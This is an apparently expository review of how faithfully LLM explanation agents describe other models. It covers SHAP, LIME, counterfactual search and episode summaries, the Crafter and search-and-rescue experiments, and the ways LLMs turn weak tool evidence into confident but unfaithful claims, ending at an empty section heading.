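# Faithfulness of explanations that LLM agents write about other models, and how claim verification filters them

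## What does an explanation agent do, and when is its explanation faithful?

Many of the models that now score loan applicants, screen patients for disease or control machinery are too complex for anyone to understand their decisions by inspecting their parameters. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain those decisions afterwards. Its methods can estimate which inputs mattered to a decision, or find a change that would have reversed it. Users need some training to choose the right method and interpret the charts and tables of numbers it returns. An explanation agent is a large language model (LLM) that does both for the user. It takes a question in ordinary language about another model, the target model, calls one or more explanation tools that return evidence about that model, and writes an answer in prose.

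*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes financial institutions experimenting with an LLM layer that turns attribution numbers and rule outputs into narratives for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. It also identifies the risk that a narrative may be plausible but not match the logic of the underlying model.

### From question to answer

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a target model π receives an input *s* and returns a decision *a* = π(*s*). A user asks a question *q* about that decision, and the agent has to produce an explanation *E*.

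A loan officer might ask an explanation agent why a credit classifier turned down an applicant. The agent first works out what information would answer the question and which tools could supply it. A "why" question requires evidence about which features mattered, while a question about what the applicant would have to change requires different information. The agent then calls the tools, and a program runs them on the classifier and converts their output to text. The LLM uses the question and this text to write a draft. Most systems built so far give the user that draft unchanged, but Kim and colleagues have the agent first test the draft's claims by running the target model.

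The agent never looks inside the target model. It has only a description of the input and the decision, plus whatever the tools return. Anything else in the draft comes from the LLM's prior, meaning its assumptions about lending, medicine or games before it has any evidence about this model. Readers can't tell from the text alone which sentences come from the prior and which come from tool results.

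The tools themselves come in a handful of kinds:

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. SHAP, the best-known method, uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a single prediction among the features, so the loan officer might see that income pushed the score up and a short credit history pushed it down.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the target model. LIME fits one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction, and the user reads the simple model's weights instead of the original's.
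- A counterfactual search looks for an input close to the original on which the target model decides differently. On loan data, a method called MACE returns the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would flip the decision.
- An episode summary picks out the moments that mattered most in one run of a game or a control task. The version that Kim and colleagues use, after a method called HIGHLIGHTS, lists the five most important time steps and what changed around them.
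- A state edit is a chosen change to the input, after which the target model runs again. It answers questions of the form "what would the model do if the applicant earned more?"

A state edit shows the target model's actual decision on an input that anyone can inspect. A counterfactual search does too, provided it accepts a candidate only after running the target model on it. Kim and colleagues call such tools "inherently faithful". Attributions, surrogates and episode summaries add a further calculation to the model's output, which often makes them more informative but also means they can mislead.

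### From dashboards to agents

Before developers used LLMs to explain models, they collected XAI methods into dashboards. One popular open-source package, explainerdashboard, shows feature importances and other analyses of a model in separate tabs. Users still have to know which tab is relevant to their question and how to read it.

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, tried to remove that burden for models that work on tables of data. In their system, an LLM translates the user's question into a short program in a purpose-built language that resembles SQL, with operations such as filtering the data, changing a feature, ranking features by importance and finding counterfactuals. A grammar restricts the LLM's output at every step, so it can only produce programs the system can parse.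 An execution engine then runs the program. In one sample conversation about a diabetes model, the user asks what would happen to patients over thirty if their body mass index rose by ten. The system filters the data, edits the feature and runs the model again, and the share of patients the model classes as diabetic rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

To answer questions about feature importance, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several settings of LIME, adds noise to the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the method whose top features change the prediction most. It uses the LLM only to read the question and composes the answer by filling in templates, because Slack and colleagues wanted to keep invented content out of the answers.

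Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer questions about a diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with the dashboard. On the questions they completed, the healthcare workers were right 91.8% of the time with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group were right 100% of the time with TalkToModel and 62.5% with the dashboard. Much of the gap came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, whose answers took several steps to find in the dashboard. The study is good evidence that conversation helps people retrieve a tool's output. But for questions about feature importance, an answer counted as right if it matched what the attribution method returned, so the study couldn't show whether that output was true of the model.

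Slack and colleagues left it to future work to have a language model write the replies from the results. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) built such an agent with GPT-4 in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. It chooses among five explanation methods, including SHAP and MACE, and elaborates on their results in free text. In their experiment, 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. Participants had either no explanations, a dashboard, a scripted chatbot or the GPT-4 agent. When a participant's first judgement was right and the AI's advice was wrong, those without explanations kept their judgement in 57% of cases on average, those with the dashboard in 29%, and those with the GPT-4 agent in 11%. He and colleagues suggest that LLM-written text can make explanations seem more plausible and so deepen over-reliance. This is a reasonable guess, but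 participants did not rate the agent's explanations as significantly clearer or more useful than the dashboard's, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

More recent agents explain policies, which are models that choose an action in each state of an environment. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five LLM agents to explain a policy for controlling water levels in four connected tanks. One agent maps the question to a tool, one writes the explanation, and three write, check and repair any code the tools need. With GPT-4.1, the system picked the right tool for 96.7% of questions, but this figure covers only the planning stage. The checking agent compares generated code with the user's request, but no agent compares the finished explanation with the policy.

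*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which an LLM explains the behaviour of vehicles in simulated traffic and can ask follow-up questions by rerunning the simulation with changes. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the LLM can request a run without another vehicle, or one in which the car keeps to its lane. After each run it writes a provisional explanation and chooses its next request, until it stops or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In the worked example, the car stays in its lane once vehicle 1 is removed, and the final answer is that the car changed lanes because vehicle 1 had moved into its path. This evidence comes from running a model of the traffic, so it is much closer to a state edit than to an attribution. It is only as good as the simulation,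 which approximates how the vehicles would really behave.

### Faithful, plausible, or merely in agreement with the tool

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines two properties that this literature distinguishes. An explanation is plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. A credit classifier hardly reasons in the usual sense, so an explanation of one is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes which input features drive the model's decisions and what the model would do if those features were different.

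Suppose a classifier rejects an applicant who has a low income and no credit history, and the missing credit history alone caused the decision. The explanation "The model rejected the application because the income was too low" is plausible, because lenders do care about income and the applicant's income is low. But it is unfaithful, because a higher income would not have changed the decision. An applicant who acted on it would waste time looking for a better-paid job.

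A third property is agreement with the tool. In the same example, suppose the agent called an attribution method that wrongly ranked income first, and the agent reported that ranking accurately. Its text agrees with the tool but is false of the classifier. Agreement matters because an agent that misreports its evidence is unlikely to be right except by luck. But checking the text against the tool's output doesn't show whether that output is correct about the target model.

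A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility from the text alone, and its agreement with the tool's output by comparing the two. Faithfulness is harder to judge because, as Agarwal and colleagues observe, there is no ground-truth explanation to compare with. People can still run the target model on other inputs and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies, so it is important that an explanation make claims definite enough to test.

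Agarwal and colleagues wrote about LLMs that explain their own answers, whereas an explanation agent explains another model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when an LLM answers a question and then explains its answer, the explanation is just the output of another run of the same model. The LLM generates it word by word to satisfy the request, without inspecting the weights or activations that produced the answer. Sarkar contrasts this with SHAP and LIME, whose results are calculated from the model they describe.

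An explanation agent has such results to draw on. Its target is also a separate model, often a small one, that the agent can run thousands of times on edited inputs. This makes the problem more tractable than self-explanation. Sarkar's objection still partly applies, because the tool results are based on the target model but an LLM writes the sentences around them. A sentence about the target model with no tool result behind it is no better supported than a well-informed guess.

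### Three policies in one game

Guesses of this kind are hard to catch when the target model does what any sensible person would expect. They are easier to catch with target models that behave differently in the same world, and Kim and colleagues built a set of these in the game Crafter.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, as a test for game-playing AI. Each game takes place in a new random world of grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The player must keep up health, food, water and rest by eating, drinking from lakes and sleeping somewhere safe. Zombies roam the grassland, in greater numbers at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. There are 17 actions and 22 achievements, some of which depend on long chains of others. For example, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe,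 which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player can only mine after making a wooden pickaxe at the table.

In the standard game the player earns a point for each achievement the first time it unlocks, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. Kim and colleagues changed the rewards and trained three policies:

- Diamond Seeker, whose reward emphasises the achievements that lead to a diamond
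- Item Hoarder, whose reward grows with the size of its inventory
- Pacifist, whose reward falls when it attacks monsters

Each policy is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its input is a list of facts about the game, such as the nearby map, inventory, health, hunger and light, rather than an image. Kim and colleagues expose these facts as 104 named features, so a state edit can put a zombie on a neighbouring square or remove a pickaxe from the inventory to show how the policy responds.

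The agent answers some of the same questions about all three policies, such as why the model collects wood and why it does not run away from monsters. An experienced player could answer both without having seen any of the policies. Making any tool starts with wood, and a player who doesn't run away presumably means to fight. But the second answer is a poor guess about a policy whose training punished attacks. The agent is told that the model has its own, unknown goals and is instructed not to rely on a stereotype of typical behaviour. Knowing the reward wouldn't be enough to explain the behaviour either, because a reward only shapes training, and a policy may learn habits that nobody designed.

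Kim and colleagues show a case in which two policies choose the same action in the same state although they have learned different decision rules. Suppose that Diamond Seeker and Item Hoarder both stand in front of a tree with an empty inventory, and both collect wood. If the state is edited so that the inventory already holds a pickaxe and plenty of wood, Diamond Seeker might turn away towards the mountains while Item Hoarder goes on collecting. In that case, the explanation "it collects wood because it needs a pickaxe" was roughly right for the first policy and wrong for the second. A reader who knew Crafter well would have accepted it for both, because it makes sense in the game and the original state and action do not distinguish the two policies.

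## How can the explanation tools be wrong about the model?

Tool results should replace such guesses with evidence about the target model, but some tools return false results about the model. This section starts with SHAP because TalkToModel, the GPT-4 loan assistant and Kim and colleagues' Crafter agent all use it.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed SHAP to explain the gap between a model's output for one input and its average output over the data. Suppose that the values of the input's features become known one at a time. Each new value shifts the output one would expect, and the feature receives that shift as its credit. The size of the shift depends on which values are already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a model with n features, the credit of feature i is

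φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method has this property while also giving absent features no credit and never lowering a feature's credit when its contribution grows.

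Their proof leaves open how to calculate v(S). A classifier trained on twenty features can't run on three, so SHAP "removes" a feature by filling in values from the data, running the model on each and averaging the outputs. It can fill in only values that occur alongside the known ones, which keeps the correlations in the data, so that a 19-year-old applicant gets the credit histories of other 19-year-olds. It can also draw the missing values from everyone, which breaks the correlations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP the first way, but this is hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the second.

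The choice can change which features appear to matter, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum showed with a tiny example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). The model is f = x1, so it never reads x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1,1), the expected outputs are:

| Values known | Correlation broken | Correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
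| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the correlation broken, learning x1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or second, and learning x2 never changes it, so x1 gets a credit of 0.5 and x2 gets 0. With the correlation kept, learning x2 first also reveals x1, so whichever feature comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25. The model never reads x2, but x2 receives half the credit, and an explanation that repeats this number points the user to a feature that can't affect the decision.

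Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should break the correlations, and the SHAP package's method for tree models has since moved in that direction. Breaking them means running the model on inputs such as (1,0), which never occur. This is harmless when f = x1, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the credits then reflect that behaviour too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches, since keeping the correlations requires further modelling of how the features depend on each other. It also notes that some researchers want a measure to capture indirect influence, and they consider it an advantage if a feature the model doesn't read gets credit.

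As of 2026, researchers hadn't settled on one definition of the Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes breaking the correlations between features as natural for debugging and causal questions, and keeping them as natural for measuring how predictive a feature is in the observed data. It also endorses an older recommendation that every paper state which Shapley value it computes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values in general violate a consistency rule for redundant features, so the problem extends beyond the two-feature example. An explanation agent is usually asked what drives the target model, which favours breaking the correlations. But a list of credits looks the same under both definitions, so the tool's output should state which one it uses.

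### What a credit implies about behaviour

A positive credit for income doesn't imply that a higher income would raise the score, and a credit near zero doesn't imply that a feature doesn't matter, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Users will probably draw both conclusions. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that made the second mistake by taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

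Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients sums a network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

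Suppose a user wants to tell from the credit alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the given input. Any rule for doing so has a worst-case success rate on models where the output rises and another on models where it falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, so no rule does better than a coin toss by this measure.

The proof works because a credit depends on the model's behaviour both near the input and far from it. One can keep the model fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until the credit takes any chosen value, so a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can receive the same credit. This requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models.

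Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the failures allowed by the worst-case theorem occur in models that people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, ran the network, and compared the results with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was near chance. These results make it hard to defend using a SHAP value to predict what would happen if the feature changed, though they don't show that SHAP fails at every task.

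### Attributions that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested something more basic. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with a value for each pixel. If it explains a trained network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways:

- They replaced the network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output down to the input or in a single layer at a time.
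- They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

When the model's weights became random, maps made from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed, and the same was true of its combination with GradCAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so a person could easily have accepted the map as an explanation.

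Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the test because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image, for example by pairing an espresso with a baboon and training the network to label the espresso. On these tasks, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks and highlighted the correct object.

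Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the sanity checks give high scores to maps that change a lot, including pure noise. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should stay blank there. When they blurred image regions and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient methods that had passed the sanity checks.

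Neither critique justifies attributions that ignore the model. Researchers still use the test, for instance to check a new image classifier's maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is now best to treat a failure as a reason to investigate and a pass as weak evidence. These experiments concerned gradient-based maps of image networks. Kim and colleagues cite them as evidence that explanation methods can be unfaithful, but the removal problem and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem are more relevant to SHAP on named features.

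### Disagreement and deception

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said that explanation methods disagreed in their day-to-day work. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who gets different explanations from different counterfactual algorithms, and cites similar conflicts between SHAP and LIME. Such disagreement lets whoever chooses the method pick the explanation that suits them. Two different counterfactuals can both be right, since a higher income and a smaller loan might each reverse the same rejection. When two attribution methods rank the features differently, it is usually harder to confirm either ranking.

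Retraining produces another kind of disagreement. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that SHAP rankings were unstable across retrained models in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each can rank first in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed. They also give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties.

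Two training runs can produce models that rely on different features, so their explanations can differ and both be correct. The error comes from reusing one model's explanation for its successor. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the feature ranking stable. But the average describes the whole group of models, and may not describe the one that made a particular decision, such as rejecting an applicant.

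A developer can also build a model to mislead the tools. LIME, and SHAP when it breaks correlations between features, run the model mostly on artificial inputs. A lender could therefore train a classifier that recognises genuine applications and decides them by ethnicity, but decides anything that looks artificial by income. The tools would attribute its decisions mostly to income. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses the same weakness by changing the model only on inputs the user isn't examining.

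SHAP scores can misrepresent a model even when they are calculated exactly. *The Explanation Game* (2025) constructs models in which the features that influence the prediction are obvious, and chooses the outputs so that those features get SHAP scores of zero while others get nonzero scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends such examples to models with continuous inputs and outputs. Because these examples were built by hand, they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

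### Surrogates and episode summaries

LIME samples inputs around the one it explains, gives the nearer ones more weight, and fits a linear model to the target model's outputs on those samples. The result depends on how wide a neighbourhood LIME uses, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's settings are chosen by rules of thumb. The linear model may not match the target model's output even at the input being explained.

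Suppose a classifier rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, and an applicant has a score of 480. If LIME samples only scores between 430 and 530, every output is a rejection and the credit score gets a weight of zero. A much wider sample would include scores on both sides of the threshold, but LIME would fit a straight line to them and turn the jump at 600 into a gradual slope. The applicant would wrongly conclude either that the score is irrelevant or that every extra point helps.

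Other surrogates imitate a whole policy with a decision tree or a list of rules. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) notes that a tree small enough to read is often too simple to be accurate. Even perfect accuracy on the data wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the two-feature example, a tree that splits on x2 would match f = x1 on every case that occurs but name the wrong feature.

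Episode summaries can mislead through the moments they select. HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when the choice of action matters most according to the policy's own reward estimates. These moments are real but may not be typical. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two policies of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike at those moments. In a user study from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who saw only unfavourable or infrequent moments tended to think that all the policies failed equally, and underrated the best one.

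The reader also has to generalise from the chosen moments to the rest of the policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed in simulations that this is less accurate when the reader generalises differently from how the summary method assumes. It also found that people generalise in different ways in different settings. An LLM reading five time steps from a game of Crafter faces the same problem and has to fill the gaps from its prior.

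### Many features and long time spans

The two-feature example has four sets of known values. Crafter's 104 features have 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, so SHAP has to estimate the credits from a sample of them. Sampling can work well when features contribute separately, but it can miss an effect that appears only in a rare combination, such as having wood, stone and a nearby table together. With more features, there are also more correlations to break when SHAP fills in missing values from other moments of play. It can combine a night sky with a daytime map, or a diamond with an inventory that has never held a pickaxe. The policy still returns an action for such a state, and SHAP uses that action to calculate the credits.

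Attributions can also mislead about long-term behaviour, because each one describes a single decision at one moment. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined a famous claim about the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The claim was that game-playing networks dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and saliency maps do light up around the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved or mirrored the bricks, the bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. The map showed only that those pixels affected the network's output in one frame, while the claim was about many frames and tunnels in general.

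They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing models that were based on saliency maps. Only three had additional experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that a model had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Despite these results, Atrey and colleagues still suggest using saliency maps for exploration and rewriting each idea as a testable statement of the form "these objects are salient, so the model has learned this concept, which results in this behaviour". Kim and colleagues defend SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS on similar grounds. Running the model on an edited input reliably shows how it behaves on that input, but someone first has to decide what to edit. Attributions and summaries can suggest broad patterns that single edits would be slow to reveal.

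Searching without such leads can take many runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can answer questions that attributions can't, but in their example it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an image model's output. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. Crafter has 5,356 pairs of features, not counting larger groups.

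An attribution saves time only if its leads are better than chance, and the experiments on local changes are discouraging for SHAP. A false lead wastes only a few tests, provided that someone runs them. A missed feature is more serious. If the attribution assigns no importance to a feature that drives the decision, the agent may never make a claim about that feature, and testing its other claims won't reveal the omission.

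## How does a language model turn weak evidence into confident claims?

An untested false lead from an attribution goes straight into the answer, and the LLM can make it sound far more certain than the tool's output did. Kim and colleagues describe how a draft can inherit noisy correlations from tools such as SHAP, and how the LLM can add plausible but incorrect causal links. In practice, these two errors break down into at least five smaller steps.

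### From a tool's output to a sentence

Suppose a classifier rejects a loan applicant who has large savings. SHAP returns credits of −0.12 for the loan amount, −0.10 for credit history and −0.05 for savings, where a negative number counts against approval. The sentences quoted below illustrate what an LLM might write from this output, or from similar output about a Crafter policy.

Uncertainty is usually lost first. SHAP often estimates its credits from a sample, so a second run might rank credit history above the loan amount. An LLM that writes "The loan amount was the main reason for the rejection" reports the ranking without that uncertainty. Sometimes the LLM has no margin of error to report because the tool returns only the estimates.

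An LLM can mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, an episode summary of a Crafter game might record that the policy placed a stone as the light faded, and the LLM writes, "The model placed the stone because night was falling." But many other features changed in the same few steps, and the summary doesn't show what the policy would have done in daylight. LLMs can make the same mistake with attributions. Given a negative credit for the loan amount, an LLM can easily conclude that "the model would have approved a smaller loan", although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably infer this from the credit alone.

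An LLM fills gaps in the evidence from its prior. Kim and colleagues give an example of a claim that might appear in a Crafter draft: "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron." Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, so this is a reasonable guess about a sensible player, but Item Hoarder might make the same pickaxe just to add an item. A draft can even contradict the state it describes, for instance by attributing an action to a wood shortage when the inventory is full of wood.

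The LLM may also "correct" a result that looks wrong. Large savings ought to help an applicant, so the LLM reports the credit of −0.05 as "The applicant's savings counted in their favour, but not enough to change the outcome." The negative sign could come from an error in the tool or a real flaw in the classifier. If the classifier is flawed, the LLM has hidden a problem that the loan officer needed to know about.

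Finally, the language model may turn a result about one input into a general rule, such as "The model does not lend to people without a long credit history." SHAP explained a single decision, and the classifier may well lend to such people when the loan is small. This error can occur even when the tool's result is accurate. If someone adds a zombie to one Crafter state and Pacifist moves away, the result is certain for that state, but "the model always avoids zombies" is still a guess.

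Researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others. They have counted sign errors in narratives written from SHAP values, and the experiments below measure how often an LLM fills gaps from its prior. Lost uncertainty, invented causes and over-general rules have less direct evidence. Kim and colleagues found that access to tools alone barely raised faithfulness in Crafter, but they scored whole explanations, so their result doesn't show how much each step contributed. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (Cano Cordoba, 2026) lists hallucination, oversimplification and conflict avoidance among the risks of using LLMs to explain decisions. Conflict avoidance could cause further errors if an applicant suggests a wrong reason for the rejection and the LLM agrees.

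Some of the added material is intentional. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes SHAP narratives that use the LLM's general knowledge to add context and reasoning to the numbers. In a pilot study it cites, participants preferred narratives to SHAP plots on a range of measures. Context often makes a table of SHAP values readable. But in prose, a general claim such as "lenders often worry about large loans" can look much like a claim about the model, such as "this model rejected the applicant because the loan was large".

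### Explaining policies whose reasons are known

To count false statements about why a policy acted, a researcher has to know why it acted. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, solved this by having LLMs explain policies that follow hand-written rules. Their main setting is a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms. A medic can rescue victims, and an engineer can clear rubble, which may hide a victim. They learn what a room contains only when one of them enters it. The pair follow one of three strategies:

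- Rescue: they clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them.
- Search: they explore every room first and only then go back to clear and rescue.
- Fixed: they move in a set pattern and ignore both rubble and victims.

The LLM had to explain a single action by the medic or the engineer. Every prompt described the game and included three sample explanations. What varied was the evidence about the policy's behaviour:

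- A decision path. Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate the policy and followed its branches for the current state. The LLM received the rules along that path as short sentences, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
- Raw state-action pairs. The LLM received a sample of states together with the action that the policy took in each.
- No behavioural evidence. The LLM saw only the current state and the action to explain.

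In the most detailed analysis, a human expert marked explanations by GPT-4, 20 for each combination of evidence, strategy and type of state. The most revealing states were ambiguous ones, in which Rescue and Search lead to the same action now but different actions on the next move. The table shows how often the explanations identified the right strategy, and its Rescue and Search columns cover only ambiguous states.

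| Evidence | Rescue | Search | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Raw state-action pairs | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| No behavioural evidence | 70% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's answers reflected an assumption that anyone in a rescue game would be trying to rescue people. With no evidence about the policy, its answers were right 70% of the time under Rescue, but only because that policy matched the assumption. The same assumption made them wrong every time under Search. A test with only Rescue policies would have made the answers look fairly well informed.

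The raw pairs hardly changed this, even though they are faithful evidence, in that each one accurately records what the policy did. They were too few and too hard to interpret for GPT-4 to infer the strategy, so it relied on its prior.

Zhang and colleagues had tried to guard against such assumptions. Their prompts stated that rubble doesn't block movement, because the LLM otherwise assumed that it did. They also specified which way was north, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the direction reversed. Finally, the prompts asked the LLM to explain the policy's behaviour and not to give its own rationale. Such an instruction may help a little, but it can't provide the missing information about the policy's goal.

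Even when given the decision path, the LLM had to infer the purpose of an action, because the path lists only the conditions that led to it. Under Search, explanations written from the path identified the strategy in at least 90% of cases. But the same explanations were usually wrong about the specific room or object that the medic or engineer was heading for. They named it correctly in only 25% of cases when the goal was more than one move away, and in 35% of the ambiguous states.

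### When true evidence did worse than none

Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false information that the LLM presents as fact. One of their examples has a medic moving west "to carry out a rescue", when in the game the medic walked straight past the victim. An earlier version of the work with the same accuracy results, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives the hallucination rates. Across seven combinations of strategy and type of state, explanations written from a decision path contained a hallucination in 0% to 15% of cases. With no behavioural evidence the range was 12% to 60%. The comparison with raw pairs is less flattering to evidence:

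| Policy and type of state | Decision path | Raw pairs | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, goal more than one move away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, goal reached on the next move | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed | 5% | 57% | 30% |

In three of these four rows, GPT-4 made false statements more often with true records of the policy's behaviour than with no records, though the gap is large only for Fixed. The first version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), found the same thing for Fixed when it counted only factual errors, not wrong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LLMs being more cautious without evidence. An LLM with no evidence makes fewer specific claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, but its explanations are also less useful. Having some evidence seems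 to make it confident enough to be specific, even when it doesn't have enough information to be right.

That explanation fits the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it separately. GPT-4 may have made some of the false statements because it misread the raw pairs and the current state, which it received as lists of zeros and ones for every room, whereas it received the decision path as plain sentences. Separating the two causes would require giving the LLM the same pairs in plain sentences. That wasn't practical at the time, because a single state took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) and the first version of the experiment had room for only five pairs. Current LLMs accept far longer inputs and read such lists better, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for an agent built today.

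The success of the decision path also calls for some caution, because the path comes from a surrogate that can be wrong about the policy. Conditions here favoured the surrogate, since decision trees can imitate hand-written rules well, and these trees matched the policies' actions in 83% to 100% of cases. The system also declined to explain any action on which the tree and the policy disagreed. For a neural network with less tidy rules, the tree could name the wrong features, and the LLM would report them just as fluently.

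Results from a second game, Pacman, hint that a vaguer explanation may be safer when the evidence is less reliable. The tree matched only 78% of the policy's actions in this game. Another LLM, GPT-4o, compared sets of three explanations with a description of the true reasons. Among the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for Pacman, GPT-4o ranked those written without behavioural evidence as the most correct in 40% of cases, against 32% for those based on the decision path and 28% for those based on the raw pairs. It still ranked the decision-path explanations as the most informative in 49% of cases. This result is an exception, since the decision path came first on both counts in most other combinations of game and LLM.

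### Right predictions from false explanations

Zhang and colleagues then asked the LLM to use its own explanation to predict the policy's next action. They found no significant correlation between the number of hallucinations in an explanation and the accuracy of the prediction.

With raw pairs from the Fixed policy, for example, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time, but it identified the strategy in only 5% of cases and the reason for the next action in none. The policy moved north and south in a regular pattern, which GPT-4 could continue without understanding that the medic and engineer were ignoring everyone who needed help. A person who relied on the explanation could therefore predict the next move correctly and still misunderstand the policy's purpose.

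Some false statements make no difference to a prediction, but a correct explanation can also be too narrow to predict from. When a Rescue policy was about to reach its goal, explanations generated from the decision path identified the strategy every time, yet predictions of the next action were right in only 40% of cases. The path covered only the current decision, and by the next move the policy had a new goal that the path didn't include.

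### Can readers spot the false statements?

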